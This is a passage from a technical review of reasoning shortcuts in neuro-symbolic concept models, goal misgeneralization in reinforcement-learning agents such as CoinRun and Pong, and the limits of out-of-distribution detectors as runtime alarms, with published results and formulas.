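Developers can also add facts to the rule, such as that a light cannot be red and green at once. A "red light" detector that fires on a pedestrian at a green light would then violate the rule, but this error is exposed only if the training images include such scenes. Song and Hoehndorf add such facts as preferences that the network may override. This raised the concept score from 0.31 to 0.36 on the driving data and from 0.22 to 0.50 on digit addition, where the added facts included which digit came first.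 The method depends on the facts being right. When they added a false fact that favoured a shortcut, giving it more weight pushed the system's concept readings towards that shortcut.

A network with accurate concepts can still give wrong answers if it also learns the rule that combines them, as concept bottleneck policies usually do. Suppose a network learns whether the sum of two digits is odd from pairs that are even-even, odd-odd and odd-even. It might score each digit 1 if odd and 0 if even, then subtract the second score from the first. This gives the right answer for all three kinds of pair, but for an even-odd pair it gives −1 instead of 1, even though both concepts are correct.

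### Training networks to disagree

Without annotations, developers can still find out which concept names are in doubt. Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024), in *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of Their Reasoning Shortcuts*, do this with an ensemble, a group of networks whose predictions they average. BEARS trains the networks one after another, all with the same rule. For each new network, training maximises

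log-probability of the correct answer + γ₁ × difference from the ensemble's average concepts + γ₂ × uncertainty about its own concepts.

The first term keeps the answers correct. The second is the KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, and it pushes the new network towards a different interpretation of the concepts. The third discourages certainty. γ₁ and γ₂ set the weights of the second and third terms.

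In the driving example, one network might report "red light" for both red lights and pedestrians, while another reports "pedestrian" for both. On an image of a pedestrian, their average is 50% for each of these two concepts. If both networks recognise green lights, their average still gives "green light" a high probability on images of green lights. High uncertainty in the average therefore identifies the concepts whose meaning the rule and the data don't determine.

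A single network usually cannot express this kind of doubt, because most neuro-symbolic predictors treat the concepts as independent given the image. If such a network gave "pedestrian" and "red light" a 50% chance each, it would also give a 25% chance to neither, which the rule would map to "go". *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* proves that networks with this assumption cannot represent uncertainty over certain combinations of concepts. An ensemble can give 50% to "pedestrian only", 50% to "red light only" and 0% to "neither". *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) calls such a group of indistinguishable combinations a confusion set, and treats equal probability across the set as the ideal.

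Marconato and colleagues tested BEARS with three neuro-symbolic systems: DeepProbLog, Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks. They measured expected calibration error, the average gap between how confident a system is and how often it is right. It ranges from 0 for a perfectly calibrated system to 1 for a system that is always certain and always wrong.

Their first dataset, MNIST-Half, contains sums of the handwritten digits 0 to 4. The researchers chose the training pairs so that only the meaning of 0 was certain. All three ordinary systems got at least 90% of the sums right but identified only about 43% of the digits correctly. Their concept calibration errors were between 0.69 and 0.71, and BEARS reduced them to between 0.36 and 0.38. On digit pairs that were absent from training, BEARS reduced the errors from 0.87 or 0.88 to between 0.32 and 0.38.

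An average gap of more than 30 percentage points is still large. But BEARS reduced the gap selectively, by making DeepProbLog uncertain about every digit except 0, the only digit whose meaning the data determined. A method could also reduce the gap by making a system less confident about everything.

Without the push to disagree, an ensemble of DeepProbLog networks had a concept calibration error of 0.64 on the training combinations, barely better than a single network's 0.69. The single network's calibration error for the sums was only 0.02, so its confidence in its answers was no help in finding the fault.

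On BDD-OIA, BEARS lowered DeepProbLog's calibration error for all concepts taken jointly from 0.84 to 0.58. It lowered the error from 0.75 to 0.14 for the concepts relevant to going forward or stopping, from 0.79 to 0.10 for those relevant to right turns, and from 0.59 to 0.02 for those relevant to left turns.

Developers can also use the uncertainty to choose which concepts to annotate. Marconato and colleagues tried this on Kandinsky, a dataset of images of simple coloured shapes. They gave DeepProbLog ten examples of red squares, then repeatedly requested labels for the objects it was least certain about. With BEARS, the model identified more than 90% of the concepts correctly after 50 requests. Without BEARS, it levelled off at about 75%, no better than when the researchers chose objects at random.

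### Later tests of BEARS

van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models*, compared BEARS with a single network that starts with every concept blank and fills them in step by step. Each step can depend on the concepts already filled in, so the network can represent the combinations that an independent one cannot. The table gives the results for DeepProbLog, with and without BEARS, and for the better calibrated of two versions of the new network.

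| MNIST-Half | DeepProbLog | DeepProbLog with BEARS | Diffusion network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums right, training combinations | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| Sums right, new combinations | 6% | 6% | 28% |
| Digits right, training combinations | 43% | 43% | 71% |
| Digits right, new combinations | 39% | 39% | 62% |
| Concept calibration error, training combinations | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| Concept calibration error, new combinations | 0.87 | 0.38 | 0.11 |

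These results confirm that BEARS improves calibration, but they also show that it did not make the digit predictions more accurate. The diffusion network improved both calibration and digit accuracy, but it still got most of the new sums wrong.

On BDD-OIA, van Krieken and colleagues found that BEARS lowered DeepProbLog's concept calibration error from 0.39 to 0.16. The diffusion network's error was 0.19. The original BEARS study also found a reduction, but it started from a joint error of 0.84, so the sizes of the two improvements are not directly comparable.

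In 2026, Song and Hoehndorf tested an adapted version of BEARS with three networks. On BDD-OIA-6c, it reduced the concept calibration error from 0.35 to 0.18. The concept F1 score was 0.29 with BEARS and 0.31 without it, a difference well within the variation between training runs. A version with only one network had a calibration error of 0.33, which suggests that most of the benefit came from combining several networks.

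BEARS did worse than the ordinary system on MNLogic, a task in which a logical formula combines three handwritten bits. The ordinary system had a concept score of 0.78 and a calibration error of 0.11, while three-network BEARS scored 0.52 with an error of 0.18. The ordinary system's score varied widely between runs, so it may often have found the right concepts by luck. BEARS trains its networks to differ from one another, which will sometimes move them away from the right concepts.

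### Is uncertainty about a concept a warning?

Before release, developers can use a BEARS ensemble to find concepts whose meanings training left ambiguous. In the ambulance example, the ensemble would flag "pedestrian" and "red light" as ambiguous before anyone installed the emergency rule, which treats them differently. Developers could then annotate those two concepts first.

This uncertainty would not show when the ambiguity became dangerous. Suppose an ensemble has two networks. One reports "red light" for both pedestrians and red lights, and the other reports "pedestrian" for both. On an image of a pedestrian, the ensemble gives each concept 50% under the original rule. The reading stays the same after the rule changes, because the detectors do not depend on the rule. An operator watching the concept display would see no change, even though the error could now kill someone.

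If the ambulance stopped whenever a pedestrian was reasonably likely, to be safe, it would stop at every red light, because the ensemble also gives "pedestrian" a probability of 50% when there is only a red light. The emergency exception would then be useless.

Comparing the actions of the individual networks is more informative. Under the original rule, both networks in this ensemble stop for a pedestrian. Under the emergency rule, the action depends on what the concept means, so one network goes and the other stops.

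The MNIST-Half results give some support for this, although there the digit pairs changed rather than the rule. With BEARS, DeepProbLog got nearly all the sums right on the training combinations and nearly all wrong on new ones. Its calibration error for the sums was 0.09 on the training combinations and 0.39 on the new ones, so its average confidence must have fallen from at least about 90% to at most about 45%. Without BEARS, it remained about 98% confident in the wrong sums. The effect was weaker for Semantic Loss, which was still about 75% confident with BEARS. These averages do not show how many individual errors an alarm based on disagreement would catch or how often it would give a false alarm.

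This alarm also works only if the networks have learned different meanings for the concepts. BEARS usually trains five to ten networks, while the driving rule with three concepts allows 823,542 shortcuts. Two networks are enough to expose an ambiguity if they differ in the right way, but there is no guarantee that any two will. Networks may also disagree because an image is blurred or a concept is hard to see, even when the concept's meaning is unambiguous.

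Agreement between networks is even weaker evidence. In their overview of shortcuts, Marconato and colleagues note that networks that perfectly fit a task without shortcuts must agree on the concepts, but that agreement does not prove a task has no shortcuts. BEARS also encourages disagreement only on the training images. If those images contain no life-size cardboard figures, every network in the ensemble may mistake one for a person, and their average prediction will then be a confident "pedestrian".

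## When an agent pursues the wrong goal, has one of its concepts changed?

An agent's rewards may not show which goal it has learned, just as a detector's correct answers may not show what it detects. If a game always puts a coin next to the right-hand wall, an agent earns the same reward whether it heads for the coin or the wall, and nobody can tell which goal it has learned until the coin is moved. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first demonstrations of this problem in deep reinforcement learning, where a neural network learns from rewards by trial and error.

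The agent behaves as if "coin" has come to mean "wall". Its concept may have changed in that way, or the network may recognise coins well but not act on them.

### Four games with ambiguous rewards

The researchers adapted games from Procgen, a benchmark that generates new levels automatically so agents cannot succeed by memorising a route. Their agents saw only pixels and usually trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels. They then tested the agents in levels that separated things that had always appeared together in training.

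In CoinRun, the agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still ran skilfully to the end and usually ignored it.

In a maze game, a mouse was trained with a reward for reaching cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When the cheese was later placed somewhere else, the mouse went to the corner anyway. The researchers also trained agents with the cheese at random spots in a region around the corner. Agents went to the cheese more often as this region grew, but they kept using the cheese's usual location as a stand-in for the cheese until the region was quite large.

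In another maze experiment, the reward was a yellow diagonal line placed at random, so the agent couldn't use position as a clue. The test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those in which it had to cross the red line to reach the gem. This was a mistake only if the developers wanted it to seek lines, because nothing in training had shown whether colour or shape mattered.

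In the last game, the agent collected keys and used one to open each chest, but only opening chests earned a reward. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so finding keys was the hard part. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. It sometimes spent the rest of the game trying to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which only showed the keys it already held.

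When the researchers placed the coin at random in 2% of CoinRun's training levels, agents missed it far less often in the tests, and more randomisation helped further. This fix is easy for anyone who already knows that the coin's position matters.

### A definition based on behaviour

Langosco and colleagues call the reward used in training the intended objective, R. Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent in a new environment still acts capably but appears to optimise a different reward, R′, and so earns little of R. For example, a robot that walks steadily to the wrong room in an unfamiliar building has misgeneralized its goal, whereas one that falls over there has lost a capability.

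To make "acts capably" precise, the researchers compare two explanations of a trajectory τ, which is the sequence of states and actions in an episode. Under the "agent" explanation, the policy is trying to maximise some reward function R. Under the "device" explanation, it follows some fixed set of responses d and has no goal. The probability of the trajectory under each is

p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) × η(R)

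p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) × η(d)

where η is the probability that the researchers assign to each reward function or device before they see any behaviour. A policy has misgeneralized its goal if its test reward is low and p_agent(τ) is greater than p_device(τ) on average. The goals that best explain the behaviour are those with the highest p(τ | R) × η(R).

They checked this definition on scripted paths through a 20-by-20 grid. Paths that went straight to the goal's old position were typically about 8 million times more probable under the agent explanation. Paths that wandered at random until they met a memorised route were about 20 times more probable under the device explanation. The calculation quickly becomes impractical as environments grow, so the conclusions about CoinRun and the mazes come from watching the agents.

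The definition does not mention concepts. It treats two policies that take the same paths as identical, even if one has an accurate coin detector and the other has none.

### Three explanations for a missed coin

At least three different faults could make an agent run past the coin.

| Explanation | What happens inside the policy | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong referent | The "coin" detector fires on the end wall, and the agent pursues whatever sets it off | The detector fires at a wall with no coin nearby |
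| Ignored concept | The detector fires on coins, but the agent runs right regardless | Overwriting "coin" does not change the actions |
| Substituted concept | The agent pursues "wall", which it detects correctly | Overwriting "wall" sends the agent somewhere else |

Better annotations can correct a concept that refers to the wrong thing, but they won't help a policy that already has an accurate detector and doesn't use it. That policy needs a different repair.

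Experiments on CoinRun offer some evidence, because the researchers examined two parts of the agent separately. The actor chooses the actions, and the critic estimates how much reward to expect. Training uses the critic's estimates to adjust the actor, and both parts share the same image-processing layers. On 950 images from different stages of a level, the critic's estimate was much higher near the end, and the presence of a coin had no detectable effect on it.

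The researchers then let the agent pass through the end wall. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the actor kept moving right and went through it all 114 times it got there. The critic had learned to value being at the wall and the actor had learned to move right, so one agent can contain two different stand-ins for the same goal.

This counts against the idea that the wall had become the actor's "coin", since the agent should then have stayed at the wall or come back to it. It isn't conclusive, because every successful training episode ended at the coin, so the agent had never learned what to do next. The actor did respond to the coin to some extent, since the agent missed it less often than Langosco and colleagues calculated for a policy that could not see it. The best-supported explanation is that the actor mostly ignored the coin and followed a direction. The researchers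 did not look for an accurate coin detector in the network, so whether it contained one remains unknown.

The evidence from the cheese maze is weaker because the mouse would take the same path whether it saw the cheese and ignored it or recognised cheese only in the corner.

In the yellow gem case, two of the explanations are hard to tell apart even in principle. We could say that the agent's "yellow line" detector fires on anything yellow, or that the agent detects yellow correctly and has made yellow the goal. An experimenter could check which is true in a concept bottleneck with a slot named "yellow line". This network has no such slot, so the choice depends on which part of it we decide to call the "yellow line" detector.

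The agent in the keys game seems to have two faults. It opens chests, so it must respond to them in some way, but it prioritizes keys, which suggests a substituted concept. It also chases the key icons in the inventory, which suggests a wrong referent, because something that detects keys in the maze also responds to pictures of them. Keys were scarce during training and the agent could soon use them, so it probably had few chances to learn the difference between keys and their icons.

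### Following the wrong paddle in Pong

The explanations are easier to separate when the policy has named concepts and readable rules. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) describes such policies for Atari games, called SCoBots. A SCoBot first lists the objects on the screen with properties such as position and size. It then uses fixed formulas to calculate relations between them, such as distance and speed, and a final stage chooses an action. The researchers train this final stage as a small neural network, then convert it into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that a person can follow.

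In Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. The tree compared the heights of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball, although the researchers had expected it to compare the height of the ball with that of the agent's paddle. Comparing the paddles worked because the game moves the opponent's paddle to follow the ball, with a small delay. In 10,000 positions sampled from random play, the correlation between the height of the ball and that of the opponent's paddle was 99.6%.

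The researchers then made the opponent invisible while it continued to play. Both the SCoBots and ordinary deep networks fell to the level of random play. Removing an object that has always been on the screen might confuse a network for other reasons. A second version of the test avoids this problem by leaving the opponent visible but freezing it after it returns the ball, and scores also dropped in that version.

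To repair the SCoBots, the researchers removed the opponent from the list of objects so that the policy could not use it. The new agents could play whether the opponent was visible or hidden. In the ordinary game they won by an average of 17.5 points, compared with 17.2 for the agents that followed the opponent, so the fault could not have been detected from those scores alone.

The evidence here clearly supports one of the three explanations, a substituted concept. The object positions were read almost perfectly from the game's memory, so "ball" and "opponent" both referred to the right objects. The final stage received the ball's correct position but based its actions mainly on the opponent. The ordinary networks failed the same test, so they also depended on the opponent, but the test doesn't show how well they detected the ball.

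An importance map highlights the parts of the screen that most affect a network's output, but it doesn't show how the network uses them. In Pong, maps of the ordinary networks had highlighted the ball and both paddles. This picture was more reassuring, because a good player watches the ball, moves one paddle and aims past the other. But the map would highlight the opponent's paddle whether the agent was aiming past it or copying its height.

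The CoinRun maps have the same limitation. They sometimes highlighted the coin as important to the critic, even though adding or removing a coin did not detectably change the critic's average estimate.

A readable tree can also reveal problems that come from the reward. In the game Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to her captive joey, but punching monkeys earns more points. The SCoBots stayed at the bottom and punched monkeys. They were pursuing the reward the game gave them, so this is not goal misgeneralization.

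### Editing the environment so that two goals disagree

In each of these experiments, the experimenter picks the intended concept and a possible stand-in, then edits the environment so that the two would lead the agent to act differently. Everything else should stay as close to training as possible. The experimenter then watches whether the agent follows the intended concept or the stand-in.

The test needs controls. An agent may hit a randomly placed coin by accident, so its success rate needs to be compared with that of a policy that cannot see the coin. The agent must also still be able to do what the developers intended. If it wanders or gets stuck, it has failed, but not necessarily because it has a different goal.

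The method needs no access to the network, so it works on almost any agent in a simulator. Its main weakness is that a person or program must first propose the stand-in. Delfosse and colleagues describe Pong agents' reliance on the opponent as previously unknown, even though Pong is one of the most familiar games in the field. More recent work has tried several ways to find stand-ins that nobody suspected.

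### Reading the policy's rules

Reading a policy can suggest the stand-in before anyone designs a test. But the SCoBots' trees are converted copies of trained networks, and a copy can behave very differently from the original. Marton (2026), in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, avoids this by training the tree itself, so the rules people read are the ones the agent uses. In a pendulum-control task where scores closer to zero are better, a neural network averaged −191, the better of two trees copied from it averaged −854, and a tree trained directly averaged −323.

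Marton tried this method on DistShift, a small grid world in which the agent must get past lava to a goal that stayed in the top right corner during training. The tree solved the task, but its rules amounted to avoiding lava and keeping an empty square on the agent's left, which made the agent follow the wall. The agent had not learned to look for the goal, and it got stuck when Marton moved the goal and the lava. A new tree, trained with random positions, included rules for recognising the goal and walking into it, and the agent solved the changed versions too.

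This supports the "ignored concept" explanation, since the tree's questions refer directly to objects in the squares around the agent. Marton presents the failure as goal misgeneralization, but it probably doesn't meet Langosco and colleagues' definition, because an agent that gets stuck is not capably pursuing another goal. The agent may just have learned a routine that suited one room.

The rules exposed the fault without a special test, which matters more for detection than what we call the fault. Marton notes that policies without readable rules failed in the same way, which could easily go unnoticed. But this approach works only if the inputs already have names and the tree is small enough to read. Marton's trees averaged about 50 nodes on five control tasks, and a policy that drives a car from camera images would be much harder to express as a readable tree.

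### Making the game easier

When nobody can read the policy, developers can try many edits to the environment without a particular stand-in in mind. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, created more than 200 variations of Atari games, most of them simpler than the originals. Agents often do worse when a game becomes harder, which proves little about what they have learned, but added difficulty cannot explain a drop in performance on an easier game.

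The researchers make these changes by overwriting the game's memory. In Pong, for example, they keep the opponent still whenever the ball moves towards the agent by replacing the opponent's vertical position with its previous value. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, they stop all the cars.

About 130 people played the games to check that the changes made them easier. Each person practised one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, then spent 15 minutes on the original and 15 on a variation. People did better on the variation in 13 games and worse in two, Bank Heist and Ms. Pac-Man. IMPALA, the best of the deep learning agents in these tests, lost more than half its performance in 10 of the 15 games, and the others generally lost more.

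Blüml and colleagues conclude that the agents had learned shortcuts. The results make this plausible but do not establish it for every game, because a change that makes a game easier for people may also make it unfamiliar to a network. An agent that has never seen a parked car on the road might misread the image even if it had not been pursuing a substitute for the intended goal.

The study helps separate these possibilities by comparing agents that received pixels with agents that received lists of objects. Colour changes had very little effect on the object-list agents but hurt the pixel agents more, which suggests that the pixel agents' detectors were at fault. Most gameplay changes hurt both kinds of agent. Because the object lists were still correct, this points to a problem in how the policies used their concepts. A drop in score on an easier game is a useful warning sign, but someone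 still has to watch the agent to find out what it is doing.

### Searching for levels where the agent fails

A program can also look for distinguishing situations automatically. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, do this by measuring regret, which is how far a policy falls short of the best possible result in a given level:

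G(π; θ) = max_π′ V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

Here θ is the level, π is the policy, and V is the total reward the policy earns on average, with later rewards counting for less. A mouse that always runs to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there and high regret when it is elsewhere. A search for high-regret levels can therefore find levels where the cheese has been moved, without anyone first guessing that the mouse is heading for the corner rather than the cheese.

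The researchers mainly use regret to improve training. A program called the adversary searches for the training levels with the highest regret, and the policy then practises on them. Ordinary training maximises average reward, so rare levels have little influence. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1 and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of levels. A mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that stops within 0.02 of the best possible average may well produce that mouse.

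Minimax regret training aims to minimize a policy's worst-case regret. If the policy can see the whole level, some policy is optimal in every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within 0.02 of that minimum can fall at most 0.02 short of the optimal return in any level, or on average across any mix of levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove both results in general form. The guarantee covers only levels that the adversary could have chosen.

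In experiments with three maze games, ordinary training taught the intended goal in a cheese maze and a keys game only when about 10% of levels included situations that distinguished it from the wrong goal. In the third game, a maze where a dish usually marked the cheese, about 1% was enough, so the 2% that worked in CoinRun doesn't hold for every game. When training used an adversary, 1% was enough in the cheese maze, and the most advanced version succeeded in all three games at every nonzero share tested, down to 0.001%.

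The same tools could help with detection. In most of the experiments, the adversary selected distinguishing levels more often than random sampling would have. Developers could run such a search against a finished policy and inspect the levels it ranks highest. They could also repeat another of the researchers' tests, which moved the cheese to 122 positions while keeping the walls and the mouse's starting point fixed. A map of where the agent succeeds would make a preference for the corner easy to see.

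High regret does not prove that the goal is wrong, because a policy will also do badly in a level that is too hard for it. The search also depends on a reward that remains correct in unusual levels, and on a way to estimate the best possible result. In the keys game, the researchers used the highest reward seen so far in each level as that estimate, and their more flexible adversary did worse than ordinary training. This happened because the agent seldom earned a high reward by luck in levels with few chests, so the program had no good result to compare the agent's usual performance with.

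### Testing preferences one pair at a time

Another approach is to test every feature on a list. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 298 maze agents to reach objects with particular colours and shapes. Some agents trained on one goal, such as a red cross, and others trained on one goal and then another. Brown and Young then gave each agent a choice between two objects, with 100 trials for each of 276 pairs. Some objects had colours or shapes that had never appeared as a goal.

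The choices were fairly consistent. For each agent trained without distracting objects, the researchers used some of its choices to give every object a single score. These scores correctly predicted which object the agent would prefer in about 90% of the remaining pairs. The tests can therefore show what an agent tends to pursue even when its developers haven't thought of a particular stand-in.

Shape usually mattered more than colour, the opposite of what Langosco and colleagues found with the yellow gem. The studies used different networks and images, and either could explain the difference. Developers cannot assume an agent will favour the same kind of feature as an agent in an earlier study.

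Brown and Young also built a model that predicts these preferences from an agent's training history. It estimates how much training on one feature raises the value of another, and stores the results in a table K. For an agent that starts with no preferences and trains fully on goal g, the value of another object x relative to the goal is

value(x) / value(g) = (x · K g) / (g · K g)

where x and g are lists of ones and zeros that mark each object's colour and shape. With the published table, an agent trained on a red cross should value a blue cross at about 63% of the original goal and a red ring at about 25%. The model predicts that it would choose the blue cross more often, because the cross shape has a much larger entry in K than the colour red.

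An agent's old goals can persist after retraining. Agents trained on one goal and then another often still valued features of the first, even when the second lacked them. A feature that appeared in both goals became more valuable to the agent and caused it to learn less about the new feature beside it. Developers who retrain an agent for a new task should therefore include its earlier goals among the possible stand-ins for the new goal.

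The model also made accurate predictions for kinds of training it had not been fitted to. A version fitted only to agents with one goal predicted the preferences of agents with two. But a version that ignored the order of the goals did almost as well, so the model may not fully capture the effect of order. The researchers also trained each agent only once, with one type of network in one type of maze.

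Testing pairs removes the need to guess which feature has become the stand-in, but that feature must still be among those tested. These tests varied colour and shape and placed the objects at random. An agent that had learned to move right, as in CoinRun, would have seemed to choose inconsistently between the objects, and the table of preferences would not have shown why.

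## Can out-of-distribution detectors give warning?

The tests in mazes and games work only if developers include the right situations before release. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector runs while the policy is in use, comparing each new input with the training data and flagging any that looks too unfamiliar. It needs no concept annotations and no list of possible stand-ins.

### How a detector scores one input

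Three common scores start from a trained classifier, which could be a concept detector or a policy that chooses among actions. The classifier's last layer gives each option k a raw number z_k, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The simplest score is the highest of these probabilities, and a low value raises the alarm. The energy score depends on the overall size of the logits:

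E = −log Σ_j exp(z_j)

Here a high value raises the alarm. Suppose a driving network chooses between "stop", "slow down" and "go".

| Input | Logits | Highest softmax probability | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary street | 6, 2, 1 | 97.6% | −6.0 |
| Street with an unknown object | 2, −2, −3 | 97.6% | −2.0 |

Each logit in the second row is 4 lower than the one above it. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the probabilities are identical and no softmax threshold can separate the two inputs. An energy threshold of −4 would flag only the second input.

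Mahalanobis distance uses the network's features, which are the activity e in the layer just before the logits. Developers calculate the average features μ_c of each class c in the training data, and a covariance matrix S that records how the features vary together. The score is the squared distance to the nearest class average, scaled by that variation:

D = min_c (e − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (e − μ_c)

A departure from the average raises the score more in directions where the training data vary little. For example, suppose two uncorrelated features have variances of 4 and 0.25. An input 4 units from the average along the first feature scores 4²/4 = 4, while an input only 2 units away along the second scores 2²/0.25 = 16.

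Developers often set the alarm threshold so that 95% of familiar inputs pass, which means that one ordinary input in 20 sets it off.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong concepts

A pedestrian detector may still recognise a person walking through heavy snow, even if that person looks unlike anything in the training data. Hodge and colleagues describe a ground robot that learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings. Neural networks often become very uncertain under black ceilings, although ceiling colour is irrelevant to the task.

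A concept can also fail on an input that looks ordinary. When the ambulance in the earlier example switches to its emergency rule, the street looks the same, so a monitor that scores images can't detect the change. It is harder to say whether a monitor would catch a pedestrian stepping out between parked cars, because the person and the cars are familiar and only their arrangement is new. We expect many scores to miss this, but the best evidence comes from a game.

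### A coin in a new place

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested OOD scores on CoinRun, the game in which agents ran past a misplaced coin. The agent played 1,000 levels with the coin moved from its usual place. It could ask for help whenever a score crossed its threshold, and a second agent trained on such levels then chose the action.

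Five of the scores, including the highest softmax probability, came from the agent's action probabilities and logits. Two more came from Deep SVDD, a network that learns to map familiar inputs close to a single point, so an input's distance from that point measures how unfamiliar it is. One version received the screen image and the other the agent's internal features.

Asking for help improved the agent's results. But with the five action-based scores, the agent mostly asked at the far wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely when it met the coin. With Deep SVDD on the internal features, it asked throughout the level, but its requests had no apparent connection to the coin. An agent that asked equally often at random moments did clearly better than one using the action-based scores and about as well as one using Deep SVDD.

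The researchers showed that a better alarm was possible by training two more policies on the test levels to decide when to ask. The policy that saw the screen asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The policy that received only the agent's internal features asked 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% without it, usually near ledges.

Trinh and colleagues infer that the agent's features do not represent the coin. If they are right, the agent lacked a "coin" concept rather than ignoring one, and no score based on those features could have flagged the coin. But the evidence is indirect. Asking for help near ledges worked very well, so the second policy could succeed without using any information about the coin in its inputs. The similar agent that Langosco and colleagues trained did respond to the coin to some extent. Training a probe to detect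 the coin from the agent's features would be a more direct test.

Random requests also did well in a larger comparison, *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), which tested 23 methods of deciding when to hand over control across 19 environments. No method was best in more than three environments, and in several, handing over at random with a well-chosen frequency beat more elaborate methods. Logit-based scores, including energy, significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in 10 environments. CoinRun was one of the 19, but the researchers changed the difficulty of its levels and not the coin's position, so the evidence on the misplaced coin still comes from the 2024 study.

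### Faults in a simulated moon lander

Other experiments show which kinds of change a detector can catch. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) fitted eight detectors to 30 normal flights of an agent that lands a simulated spacecraft, then tested them on nine faults, with 20 flights for each. It measured AUROC, which here is the chance that a detector gives a higher score to a reading taken after the fault than to one from the same moments of a normal flight. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

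| Fault | AUROC of best detector | Average wait for its alarm (maximum 334 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise in the readings | 0.999 | 0.1 |
| Readings shuffled in time | 0.999 | 0.0 |
| Readings dropping to zero | 0.998 | 0.9 |
| Sudden shift in all readings | 0.997 | 0.0 |
| Craft moves further at each step | 0.927 | 297 |
| Engine control sticks | 0.919 | 45 |
| Craft gradually begins to move further | 0.869 | 326 |
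| Readings arrive late | 0.697 | 323 |
| Craft moves further only when the main engine fires | 0.636 | 334 |

The late readings come closest to a concept that changes meaning, because the number labelled "height" gives the craft's height from up to ten steps earlier. The agent could get each of these values on a normal flight, so a score based only on single readings cannot reveal the fault. Even the best detector, with its threshold set to catch 95% of the late readings, would also have flagged 85% of normal ones.

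The shuffled readings also consist of familiar values, yet the best detector caught them almost perfectly. It summarises several consecutive readings, and shuffling makes the values jump from one reading to the next. A detector can therefore flag an unusual arrangement of familiar parts, provided its score depends on the relation that has changed. In CoinRun, that relation is the coin's position relative to the wall.

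A detector that ranks inputs well may still raise its alarm too late. For the craft that moved further at each step, the detector with the highest AUROC predicts the next state from the current state and action. Its threshold was the highest score from a set of normal flights, so it took 297 steps on average to raise the alarm. The detector that summarises consecutive readings had a slightly lower AUROC of 0.899 but took 27 steps.

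A detector's measured performance also depends on which readings are compared. When Mittag and colleagues compared readings from before and after each fault, one detector had an average AUROC of 0.901. But its score tended to rise late in a flight even when nothing was wrong, and comparing faulty and normal flights at the same moments lowered the average AUROC to 0.539.

### Uncertainty and distance are different from novelty

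Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that results like these are poor because the detectors measure the wrong quantities, not just because their scores are badly tuned. A logit-based score measures how unsure a network is about which of its known labels to assign. A feature-based score measures how far an input's features lie from those of the training data. Neither is the probability that the input came from a different distribution.

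A network learns features that separate its training classes, and training does not reward it for learning others. In one experiment, an image classifier trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks told them apart with 95% accuracy. When it was shown dogs, their features overlapped almost entirely with those of the cats. Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the three known classes with an AUROC of 0.537, where 0.5 is chance.

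This failure is especially bad for anyone monitoring a concept, because the inputs most likely to cause a false firing are among the least likely to trigger the out-of-distribution alarm. A "cat" detector fires on a dog because the dog's features resemble a cat's, and the distance score stays low for the same reason.

Logit-based scores can flag familiar inputs and miss new ones. Many photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories, show more than one object, which lowers a network's confidence in any single label. In one test, the scores separated these photographs from images of new categories with an AUROC of only about 0.6. In another test, a network was trained to tell cars from trucks. It classified dogs as trucks with about as much confidence as it did real trucks.

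They also tested 14 networks on three collections of images from outside ImageNet. When the threshold on the highest softmax probability was set to accept 95% of ImageNet images, it also accepted an average of 66.5% of the outside images. For three other logit-based scores, including energy, the average acceptance rate for outside images was also above 60%.

Detectors had similar trouble with a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. At the same kind of threshold, four detection scores failed to flag 95% to 96% of sentence pairs from image captions and 83% to 88% of those from a question-answering dataset. Whether the caption result is a failure depends on the purpose of the alarm. "Follows from" means the same thing in captions as in the training text. If the model still judges captions correctly, the detectors have missed a new source of text but no change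 in meaning.

### Larger models and combined scores

Li and colleagues tested the usual remedies and found that larger networks with more training data helped. The softmax threshold failed to flag 83% of images from categories outside ImageNet when used with ResNet-18, a small network, and 56% when used with ViT-G/14, a very large one pretrained on images from across the internet.

To estimate how much error the features themselves cause, the researchers trained a linear classifier on both familiar and unfamiliar images. A real detector would not have the unfamiliar images to train on. Even with ViT-G/14's features, the classifier's AUROC was more than 5 percentage points below perfect. The researchers call this error irreducible, which is slightly too strong, since a non-linear classifier might do better with the same features. The practical detectors, however, did worse than the linear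 classifier.

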